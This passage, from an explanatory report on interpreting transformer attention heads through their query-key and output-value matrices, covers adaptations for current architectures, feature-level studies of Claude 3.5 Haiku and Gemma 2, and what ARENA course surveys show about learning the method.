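In the John-and-Mary test, McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. Later heads made up for part of the loss, and two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of that compensation. Backup heads, which start copying the name when the original heads are missing, also contributed.

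The weights predict both responses. Multiplying the matrices for Q-composition shows that when the original heads copy a name, suppression heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the original heads should therefore weaken the suppression and strengthen the backup. But experiments with the running model again showed that this explanation is incomplete. Removing the part of the original heads' output that directly represents the name hardly changed what most backup heads did, so they must rely on something else in that output.

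### Two heads and sixty sequences

Adhikari's one-layer model is small enough that its weights and behavior can be compared on every possible input. Each sequence consists of a start token, two names, a repeat of one of those names, and a separator. The model must answer with the name that appeared only once. With six names, there are 60 sequences. The model was trained on all of them, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it could handle new ones.

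A model with just one head attended about equally to both names and gave each a probability of about 50 per cent. In the two-head model, the first head also attended equally to the first two names, and all its output-value eigenvalues were positive. Both the weights and the attention pattern therefore suggest that it raises both names, which can't answer the question by itself. The second head attended mainly to the repeated name and to the name that appeared once. Its output was closest to the direction "correct name minus wrong name". Adding this to the first head's output cancels the wrong name:

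$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

The second head's output-value eigenvalue score was 0.55. From this number alone, a student might mistake the head for a weaker copying head and miss that it also suppresses the wrong name. The cancellation isn't exact, because the head's output also points partly along the sum of the two names.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and removed one kind of composition at a time by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent without Q-composition, 93.33 per cent without V-composition and 26.67 per cent without K-composition. By contrast, induction in Elhage and colleagues' model depended on K-composition.

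The largest of these drops also shows how an ablation can mislead. If the model had lost only the information about which name was repeated, it could still have guessed between the two names and been right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means it almost always chose a wrong answer. The subtraction probably gave the second head queries unlike any that occurred in training, so the drop overstates how much the missing information contributed to accuracy.

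## Applying the split to current language models

GPT-2 and the small teaching models have heads like the one in the derivation, each with its own four matrices and a plain dot product for the score, but few recent models do. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 entries in an online gallery of language models by attention type. Only three used the classic form, including GPT-2 XL. Another 65 used some form of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and 24 used variants of the multi-head latent attention mentioned earlier. The gallery lists several versions of some models, so these figures count releases rather than independent design decisions.

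Students can still compute a query-key and an output-value product for each head in current language models, but the products need extra factors, some of which depend on the text.

### Normalisation adds a scale for each token

Many current models apply RMSNorm to the residual vector before an attention layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\gamma \odot x}{S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m x_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

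Here $\gamma$ holds one learned gain for each of the *d* coordinates, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As with layer normalisation, one can fold everything into the weights except one scale per token, a split that Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use in *QK-Normed MLA*. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the score and the message become

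$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\,(\Gamma W_{QK}\Gamma)\,x_j}{S(x_i)\,S(x_j)}, \qquad m_j = \frac{(W_{OV}\Gamma)\,x_j}{S(x_j)}$$

The matrices in brackets are exact for every text, and only the scales require running the model. The scales are positive, so they never change the sign of a score or the direction of a message. But $S(x_j)$ differs between sources, so it can change which source gets the most attention.

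In the two-token head, doubling the source vector doubled its message and raised its share of the attention. With RMSNorm, doubling the vector has almost no effect, because the scale $S(x_j)$ doubles too. The scale also makes the terms of a path expansion depend on one another, since anything that lengthens the residual vector weakens every other contribution to it.

Some models normalise a layer's output as well. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that Gemma 4 normalises both before and after each layer. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, describes OLMo 2 as normalising only after. The output scale depends on the sum of all the heads in the layer, so when one head writes a large vector, the contributions of the others shrink and the heads are no longer independent. Freezing the scales at their values for a given text makes the sum over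 heads exact again, but only for that text.

### Rotary positions give one query-key matrix per distance

Rotary position encoding turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, then

$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K x_j = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R(j-i) W_K\, x_j$$

With rotary position embeddings, the query and key rotations combine into a single rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has a separate query-key matrix for each distance. Each matrix is exact and has a rank no higher than the head dimension. The plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the matrix for distance zero, so it describes only how a token attends to itself. To test for a previous-token head, a student should use $W_Q^T R(-1) W_K$, the matrix for attention to the token one position back.

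The rotation turns each pair of coordinates at its own speed, like the clock hands in the pointer-arithmetic exercise. If a head has only one pair, which turns by 1 radian per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 one token back, −0.42 two tokens back and −0.99 three tokens back.

Heads in real models rotate their coordinate pairs at many different speeds. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) uses settings that, for 128 rotated coordinates, turn the fastest pair by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 2.5 millionths of a radian. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 0.0025 radians. A head can therefore use its slow pairs to match content at almost any distance and its fast pairs to pick out the previous token.

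Rotation also removes most of the freedom to change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ without changing the scores. If every pair of coordinates turns at a different speed, a change to $W_K$ can cancel a change to $W_Q$ only if it rotates and rescales within each pair. In a 64-dimensional head, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. A single query coordinate therefore means a little more than in GPT-2, because its pair determines how quickly the match changes with distance.

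None of this affects $W_{OV}$, because values don't rotate. Some models rotate only part of each head, which makes the query-key matrix the sum of a fixed matrix and one that varies with distance. Others have no position encoding in some layers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a repeating pattern of three local layers, which rotate queries and keys and attend only to nearby tokens, and one global layer without position encoding. In the global layer, a head's query-key matrix is the same at every distance, so this layer is a good place for a student to start.

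### Grouped heads read the same things

In grouped-query attention, each head *h* keeps its own query and output weights but shares the key and value weights of its group *g*:

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g$$

The query-key and output-value products remain exact when several query heads share the same key and value weights. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, has 14 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues analyzed it by copying the shared weights for each query head and treating the result as ordinary attention.

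Copies of the shared $W_K$ and $W_V$ can make the heads look more independent than they are. The seven heads in each of this model's groups can have different query and output matrices, but none of them can use information that $W_V^g$ discards. Any measure that uses only $W_K$ or $W_V$ gives the same result for the whole group. If two of these heads have the same attention pattern, their combined output-value matrix is $(W_O^a + W_O^b)W_V^g$, whose rank is at most the head dimension. The rank could be twice as high for two GPT-2 heads, which have separate value matrices. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that one can't rescale the shared weights for a single head, because the change requires the same compensating factor in every head of the group.

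The global layers of Gemma 4 31B have only four key-value heads each and use unified keys and values. If one matrix serves as both $W_K$ and $W_V$, the query-key and output-value products share a factor, so changing that matrix affects both where a head attends and what information it moves.

Multi-head latent attention separates content from position. Han and colleagues write its score as a content term plus a smaller rotary term. Apart from any normalisation scales, the content term uses the same query-key matrix whatever the distance between tokens.

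### Query-key normalisation and output gates

Many recent models also normalise the queries and keys themselves. The developers of Qwen3 introduced this step for stable training, as *The novelty exposed* quotes them, because very large scores can disrupt it. In the design described in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the model normalises first and rotates afterwards. With gain matrices $\Gamma_q$ and $\Gamma_k$, the score is then

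$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, \Gamma_q\, R(j-i)\, \Gamma_k\, W_K\, x_j}{S(q_i)\,S(k_j)}$$

The numerator is still bilinear, so its matrix is exact and students can compute it from the weights. The whole score isn't bilinear, because $S(q_i)$ and $S(k_j)$ also depend on the residual vectors. The query scale divides every score in a row, so it changes how sharply the head attends but not the order of the sources. The key scale can change the order. If two sources have numerators of 6 and 4 and key scales of 3 and 1, their scores are 2 and 4, so the second source gets more attention.

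Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use the length of their keys. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between texts and kept the directions fixed. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with query-key normalisation. The second rise is tiny, as expected, because normalised keys have nearly equal lengths, so swapping them changes little. The rise with standard attention means that a student who compares only the directions of keys in such a model misses information that the model uses.

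Implementations of query-key normalisation differ in ways that matter for studying one head. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise normalisation, with a separate scale for each head, from layerwise normalisation, with one scale for all the queries in a layer and another for all the keys. With a layerwise scale, a head's scores depend on the other heads' queries and keys. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that the layerwise form is common. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 use learned gains, while Gemma 3 and OPEN-1B use none.

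An output gate changes the output-value matrix from $W_O W_V$ to $W_O G_i W_V$, where $G_i$ is a diagonal matrix of gate values for destination $i$. The model computes these values, which lie between 0 and 1, from the destination and multiplies the averaged value vector by them before applying $W_O$. A single gate value for the whole head only changes the strength of the output. Separate values for each coordinate can also change its direction, so the same source can contribute different information to different destinations.

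These changes often occur together, as the following examples show. All except Arcee's model and Gemma 4 come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* and date from October and November 2026. All six use grouped-query attention.

| Model | Positions | Query-key normalisation | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Rotary | Yes | Not listed |
| Arcee Trinity Large | Rotary in local layers, none in global | Yes | Yes |
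| Domyn Edge | Rotary in local layers, none in global | Yes, with gains for keys only | Not listed |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | Rotary in local layers, none in global | Yes, without gains | Yes |
| Marin's base model | Half of each local head rotary, none in global | Not listed | Yes |
| A 33-billion-parameter coding model | Rotary | Not listed | Not listed |

### Why deep layers need features instead of tokens

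With these corrections, students can compute the query-key and output-value products for any layer. Multiplying these products by the embeddings to get a token-to-token table is much less useful in a deep layer, because the residual stream there contains the outputs of many earlier layers.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. A table of tokens could not explain this, because the later head's keys read information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at "a" after attending from there to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27.

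To make such information visible, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, such as "this text is about Zambia". If $v_f$ is a feature's direction and $a_f(i)$ is its strength at position *i*, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^T W_{QK} v_g \;+\; \text{terms with the bias and the error}$$

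The number $v_f^T W_{QK} v_g$ comes from the weights and replaces an entry in the full QK circuit. Similarly, $v_t^T W_{OV} v_g$ measures how strongly the head turns feature *g* at the source into feature *t* at the destination. The sum is exact only if it includes the error, meaning whatever the features don't capture. In a model that normalises queries and keys, students must also divide by the query and key scales.

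Kamath and colleagues used this expansion on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, "Aunt Mary Sue" appears near the start and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", so the next word should be "Sue". The attention score rose because the feature for "Mary" matched a feature for "the token after Mary", and the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself. The cross terms were weak. A table with two strong diagonal entries and weak ones elsewhere has rank 2, so no single pair of directions could explain this head's attention. The researchers say even this picture is greatly simplified.

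Another test used a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally". When the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature was removed from the keys of the relevant heads (about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads), the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead.

In the same article, a model has to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and others attend if they don't. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for the first kind of head and mostly negative for the second, which students could check without any features. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

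### Feature tables for Gemma 2

The feature-to-feature entries depend only on weights, so one can list the largest without running the model. An independent researcher did this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using about 16,000 features with automatically written labels. The researcher found the output-value links generally easier to interpret than the query-key links. In one head, for example, features for scientific studies raised a feature for verbs describing completed actions, which are common in scientific writing. Other strong links made no sense, such as one between a programming feature and a feature for masculinity.

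The comparison wasn't quite fair to the query-key side because the calculation left out rotary positions, which affect that side but not the output-value side. The query-key tables therefore describe only distance zero. The researcher also left out the MLP layer, judged the links without a formal test, and called the work quick and probably not optimal.

The tables also contain fewer separate findings than they seem to. In another head, features labelled "conditional phrases" and "performance metrics" each scored about 0.32 or 0.33 with themselves and about −0.32 or −0.33 with each other. These four entries are one finding, because the head maps the two features to opposite ends of the same direction, which gives the table a rank of almost exactly 1. Several of the strangest output-value links come in similar groups of four, so the labels may be less informative than the direction the features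 share.

### Finding directions without an autoencoder

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid pretrained features altogether. They choose a property in advance, such as "is a fruit", and compare keys that match the query with keys that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

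The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values gives its rank.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, had rank 1, giving five dimensions in total. Swapping the keys' coordinates in these dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to another, so the heads must also use something else.

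Other prompts stated which object was in which box and asked about one object. Some heads attended to the right box using the object's place in the order, which usually took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which usually took nine or ten. Changing both sets of coordinates moved most of the attention, while changing random directions had a negligible effect. The method measures how much of a score a property explains, but only for properties that someone thought to test. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for low-dimensional signals that determine where heads attend.

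### Four heads in a production model

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head does across a broad range of text and calculates feature attributions for both the query-key and output-value products. They used it to study four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The head for rhyming text mentioned earlier is the clearest case. It matches loosely, by sound, but copies the exact token it attends to. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". Its largest query-key term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its largest output-value term pairs the feature "the current token is a line break" with the feature "say a line break".

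A second head was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviors. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same for long words that the tokenizer splits. The head's queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three behaviors. The explanation was still incomplete, because when the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed this limit.

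The third head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its output-value side always copied content from the source. Its query-key side matched many features that mark content as relevant. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but $W_K$ maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a few examples and can't yet describe the function precisely enough to test it.

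The fourth head is the one from the Zambia example. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is in another. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the average was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for countries and foreign cities. This explains the head's attention in these sentences well, but many ordinary texts that activate the head don't fit the pattern, so the researchers call it only part of what the head does.

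### Is a head the right unit?

The line-width head shows a more basic problem with interpreting models one head at a time. If a head has several functions, ablating it disrupts all of them, so the experiment can show that the head matters without showing what it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes this argument and cites an earlier example from a four-layer transformer. The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which one function is spread over several heads and none of them can be understood alone.

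Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, made up of 100,000 features. Each feature reads one direction at the source token and writes one direction at the destination token, moving information through its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

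The version with mixtures can always put all its weight on one head, so it should do at least as well. The evidence for superposition is therefore the size of the gap, which the team called a moderate reason to believe in superposition within a layer. They also trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some functions extend across layers. However, they had chosen these layers for their clear induction heads, so part of the reduction could come from similar heads doing the same job in both layers. They ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

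A year later, the evidence was still indirect. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, suspect that attention superposition exists but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want to find a behavior that is hard to understand in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

An attention head can have several functions without superposition. An MLP neuron writes to only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write to as many directions as it has internal dimensions. It could write information about years along one direction and line width along another, and later layers could read each separately. To separate the functions of such a head, we can divide its matrices into smaller parts.

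It isn't clear how small the parts should be. Several existing methods, including the 2025 replacement layer, give each feature a single output direction, so a head that can copy any token gets split into many features. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar attention patterns, they found groups of every size, so no number of dimensions stood out as natural. Single directions also worked poorly on the query-key side. When the team tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of single directions, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspect that single directions may not be enough, which would fit the nine or ten dimensions that Lee and colleagues found for an object's identity.

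The two-matrix split doesn't depend on the head being the right unit. Luger and colleagues expect a better unit to look roughly like an attention head, with its own query-key and output-value sides. The 2025 results suggest studying the two sides together, because features trained with information about where they would move were somewhat easier to interpret than those trained without it. As a next step, Luger and colleagues propose replacing the line-width head with three new heads, one for each behavior, and checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's output.

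## What courses report about learning

Several courses and tutorials teach the query-key and output-value matrices, using quite different tasks. Most publish no figures on how much people learn. The exception is the AI safety course ARENA, which surveys its participants. Its questions cover a whole week of material, and the two matrices are only one topic from that week.

### From a lecture to a week of exercises

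Chris Olah first publicly presented the split into query-key and output-value matrices in late 2021, in a Stanford guest lecture called *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. Stanford's *cs25 v1* page lists an understanding of attention or one of three other courses as the prerequisite, so the audience already knew the usual presentation. They were expected to follow a derivation and ask questions. Olah opened with a puzzle, the sudden improvement in in-context learning during training, and introduced the matrices as tools for solving it. He called it "an illusion" that $W_O$ and $W_V$ are different matrices, because a model always uses them together. That is fair for a trained model, but Vashisht and Ramaswamy's experiments showed that keeping the factors separate changes how a model learns.

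One student suggested that the output-value side learns under supervision while the query-key side is closer to unsupervised. Olah replied that every part of the model gets its training signal from the final output, though the output-value side perhaps gets it more directly. We can make this exact by differentiating the head's output $h_i$ with respect to one attention score. If $m_j$ is the message from source *j*, then

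$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(m_j - h_i)$$

Raising a source's score changes the output only if that source's message differs from the head's current weighted average. In the two-token example from the derivation, the first source has a weight of 0.881 and a message of 2, and the output is 1.881. The output therefore changes at a rate of 0.881 × (2 − 1.881), or about 0.105, per unit of that source's score. If both messages were the same, the query-key matrix would get no training signal from this text. So the student had noticed a real difference between the query-key and output-value sides, although the same loss trains both.

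Nanda wrote his glossary because the field's jargon was scattered across papers that weren't designed as introductions. Readers use it to look up terms they already have questions about, while viewers of his videos follow a paper from start to finish. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he and Charles Frye, a teacher at Full-Stack Deep Learning, read the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Nanda hopes newcomers can follow, but expects viewers to get more out of it if they have read the article by Elhage and colleagues first.

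The October 2024 Bau Lab chapter by Demidov and Goswami comes with a notebook that runs a small model. Learners type in their own text, look at plots of the attention heads, and decide which ones are induction heads. They practice recognizing the behavior, whereas students doing Anthropic's problem set produce it by choosing weights.

ARENA requires the most work. Participants spend four or five weeks in a London office, programming in pairs with teaching assistants nearby. One week covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability. At the start of 2026, ARENA listed its topics as GPT models, training and sampling, TransformerLens, induction heads, the John-and-Mary test, superposition, linear probes, inference-time intervention (changing a model's internal vectors as it runs) and sparse autoencoders.

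*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a LessWrong post by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes a week with about six hours of work a day, or about 30 hours in total. For the last three days there were five or six large notebooks to choose from, and the writer got to two of them as a participant. Two people can therefore spend very different amounts of time on attention circuits in the same week.

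### Patterns and messages

Most of these settings start with queries, keys and values, and then combine the matrices to interpret a model. McCormick arrived at the same products in 2025 while thinking about efficiency, when multi-head latent attention led him to merge the matrices. At first he thought he might have made a big discovery, but he then found that interpretability researchers had been using the idea for years. He had written about transformers for a long time without coming across it, which suggests that ordinary tutorials rarely included it.

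His series starts by giving each head its own output matrix, then merges the query-key and output-value pairs and treats the merged form as the basic definition of attention. It then addresses the inefficiency of running the merged matrices. Splitting them into queries, keys, values and outputs is one solution, and grouped-query and latent attention are others. This order presents queries and keys as a way of saving work, so learners don't have to wonder what each one means.

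McCormick also compares a head to an MLP layer. In the column notation used here, each source token supplies a pattern vector $p_j = W_{QK} x_j$ along with its message $m_j$. If *f* is the MLP's activation function, and $u_k$ and $w_k$ are the input and output weights of neuron *k*, the two layers compute

$$\text{MLP: } \sum_k f(u_k \cdot x_i)\, w_k \qquad\qquad \text{head: } \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(p_j \cdot x_i)\, m_j$$

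A head behaves like a small network with one neuron for each token it can attend to. Unlike an MLP's neurons, which stay the same after training, these neurons change with the text. In the two-token example, the first neuron has input weights (2, 0) and output weights (0, 2), and the second has input weights (0, 0) and output weights (0, 1). The comparison is imperfect because an MLP neuron's activation doesn't depend on the other neurons, whereas the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores.

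The new names can confuse someone who reads both literatures. McCormick's "pattern" is a vector for one token, but in the article by Elhage and colleagues the attention pattern is the whole table of weights. He says the series also leaves out how heads combine, so a learner who stops there can describe any single head but can't explain induction, which needs two heads. McCormick strongly believes his version gives people a better mental model, but he doesn't report trying it on a class.

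### ARENA's surveys

ARENA has published survey results for five courses. In autumn 2024, ARENA 4.0 asked its 33 participants at the end of the course how confident they were about three interpretability tasks, and they averaged 5.64 out of 7. It did not ask them at the start, so the results don't show how much of that confidence they already had.

The questions have been comparable since 2025. Participants at ARENA 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 rated themselves before the first day and again on the last, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives their average confidence in mechanistic interpretability as a whole and in tasks that involve identifying circuits.

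| Course | Dates | Respondents | Interpretability | Identifying circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 4.3 to 7.9 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. ARENA gives the starting score as 3.4 elsewhere in its 6.0 report, but that passage also repeats the 5.0 scores for two other subjects, so it may be left over from the earlier report. The final score for 8.0 is 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the section on the week. Whichever figures are correct, every group finished the course much more confident than it began.

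ARENA 8.0 also asked participants how confident they were about building a one-layer transformer from scratch, which is closer to this report's subject. Average confidence rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves the top score at the end. But someone can build a working transformer with separate query, key, value and output matrices without ever multiplying any of them together, so these ratings don't show whether participants understood the combined query-key and output-value matrices.

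### Why the ratings say little about the two matrices

Confidence rose by similar amounts in subjects that don't use the query-key and output-value split. At ARENA 7.0, it rose by 3.3 points for interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 3.4 for designing tests of language models. In the other three courses, it rose least for interpretability among the three subjects. Much of the gain probably came from features common to the whole course, such as full-time study, a partner to work with and help within reach.

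The final survey also came three weeks after the interpretability week ended. In between, participants studied two other subjects and did their own projects, some of which may have involved interpretability. A survey on the last day can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the projects, and it can't show what people remember six months later.

Participants' standards may change as well. Some people at ARENA 6.0 said they had learned how much they didn't know, so their first ratings had been too generous. Suppose someone starts at 5, later decides that 3 was right, and finishes at 6. The survey records a gain of 1, but the gain is 3 by the person's new standard. ARENA 7.0 therefore asked people to judge their own first ratings, and about equal numbers thought the ratings had been too high, too low, or accurate. At ARENA 8.0, most thought their first ratings had been accurate,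 many of the rest thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. The recorded gains could therefore be too small or too large.

These were also unusual students. ARENA used a coding test and interviews to choose the 8.0 group from 571 applicants, and 12 of the 26 who finished held or were working towards a doctorate. The results exclude one other person, who left partway through. An explanation that works for this group might not work for undergraduates seeing attention for the first time.

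The main limitation of the surveys is that they measure confidence, which nobody checked against performance. Participants at ARENA 7.0 were more confident about identifying circuits (8.7) than about interpretability in general (7.0). They may have become good at identifying circuits, or they may have been thinking of the ones in the exercises, where the answer was known and a teaching assistant could help.

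None of the courses and tutorials described here reports a controlled comparison of the two-matrix view with the usual four-matrix presentation, a test of whether students can apply the two-matrix view to an unfamiliar model, or a systematic study of students' mistakes. A simple experiment would be to teach two similar groups for the same number of hours, one with the query-key and output-value products and one without. Both groups would then see an attention plot for a new head and predict what happens if someone changes a token the head doesn't attend to. Students who understand K-composition should realize that the plot may change.

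### A crowded week

ARENA still spends one week on interpretability, though the amount of material has grown. After the 7.0 course, it added exercises on linear probes, on activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors) and on attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a given prompt. It also wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five exercise sets that each take one or two days.

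Some participants at ARENA 6.0 wanted two weeks for interpretability. At ARENA 8.0, several people found the interpretability week more intense than the rest, and some said they got through only about half the material. One asked whether the course should emphasise mechanistic interpretability less because the industry's priorities were changing. The week was still the most popular, the favourite of 9 of the 26 participants, down from 15 of 29 at ARENA 7.0.

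Average confidence in interpretability was lower at the end of 8.0 than at the end of 7.0, but the new material isn't necessarily the reason. The 8.0 group had fewer experienced software engineers and more academics from other fields, and its final scores were also lower in the other subjects.

### Exercises or research sprints

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at the fellowship programme MATS, argues that the course should teach something different because new AI safety researchers mainly lack practice in doing research. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests to check it. Real research involves choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding what to do when the result makes no sense.

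Under the proposal, participants would spend an optional first week on research engineering, followed by four one-week projects, the first in interpretability. Before the course, applicants would learn the contents of the existing notebooks on their own, including the query-key and output-value matrices, and show that they had done so in an automated quiz.

James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that he would expect four weeks of projects to be more effective if everyone arrived knowing the material. He doubted enough people would, because people generally struggle to get through it alone. He also thought beginners would need more help with open-ended projects than with exercises. Another commenter predicted participants would be rusty and spend part of each week redoing the notebooks.

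A commenter who had worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, wanted the projects to follow such courses, not replace them. Participants rated ARBOx 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills. The commenter warned that end-of-course ratings can mislead and said a six-month follow-up was under way.

The most detailed support for the proposal came from a former ARENA participant who had since completed MATS. This person enjoyed the course and rated the materials highly, but wrote that solving its problems "has not transferred into doing better research for me to a significant extent". The main benefits had been confidence, friendships and contact with researchers. The commenter added that coding agents can now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. This is one person's judgment, without a comparison, but it is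 the only account here that deals directly with transfer. The commenter made an exception for the material closest to the two matrices, rating how transformers work and a few parts of the interpretability material as much more important than the rest. They thought most of what was really valuable would fit into one week.

The complaint about ready-made tests applies to some of the work in earlier sections. A program can check whether a student's $W_{QK}$ is correct, but not whether an ablation should preserve the attention patterns. Students have to learn to justify that choice.

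Leaving the details to coding agents is also risky, because code can run without errors and still be wrong, as happened with the library behind the faulty composition diagram of 2021. Exercises in matrix algebra prepare students to catch such mistakes, but a week-long project might never require the algebra.

### Where learners get stuck

Participants in ARENA 4.0, who had passed a coding test, rated the exercises about 7.5 out of 10 for difficulty. ARENA lists the start of the interpretability week among the most demanding parts of the course, and is considering bookable sessions with teaching assistants and afternoon drop-ins for such days. One participant in ARENA 8.0 was grateful that the assistants patiently went over "the math parts again and again".

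Part of the difficulty is in the code. A participant at ARENA 5.0 described gaps in understanding "especially around einops, Pytorch etc." that programming partners helped to fill. PyTorch is the software library in which people write most of these models. Einops is an add-on that lets the programmer name the dimensions of a table of numbers. With an index for each dimension, the two products become

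$$(W_{QK})_{ab} = \sum_d (W_Q)_{da}\,(W_K)_{db}, \qquad (W_{OV})_{ab} = \sum_d (W_O)_{ad}\,(W_V)_{db}$$

*d* ranges over the 64 dimensions inside the head, and *a* and *b* range over the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Neither formula contains a transpose. A learner who names the dimensions only has to remember to sum over the one inside the head, however the library stores the matrices. The notation takes time to learn, but it keeps learners from mixing up the row and column formulas without noticing, as described in the first section.

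Another participant at ARENA 5.0 said that broadcasting had become "more like second nature". This is PyTorch's rule for combining tables of different shapes, and it can also go wrong silently. Suppose the exponentials of two tokens' attention scores are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows add up to 1 and 4, so the second row of the attention pattern should be 0.75 and 0.25. If a student divides the table by the plain list (1, 4), PyTorch matches the list to the columns, and the second row becomes 3 and 0.25. PyTorch gives no error message because the table is square and the list fits either way. Students can catch the mistake by checking that every row adds up to 1.

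None of the participants quoted in ARENA's reports mentions transposes, so there is no direct evidence of how often transposes cause trouble. The teaching material does make mistakes easy. In a machine-made transcript of the Stanford lecture, Olah calls the output-value product $W_V W_O$ at one point and $W_O W_V$ later. McCormick labels his merged matrix *VO*. Speakers tend to name the value matrix first because the head uses it first, but with column vectors it has to be written second.

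Attention plots cause a different problem because they are so easy to read. In the Stanford lecture, Olah said that people look at them all the time and warned that composition can make them misleading. The Bau Lab notebook teaches learners to find induction heads in such plots, which they can do without knowing how the heads work. Demidov found the paper by Olsson and colleagues easy and engaging to read, but the hardest part for him was understanding the mechanism of the induction head itself.

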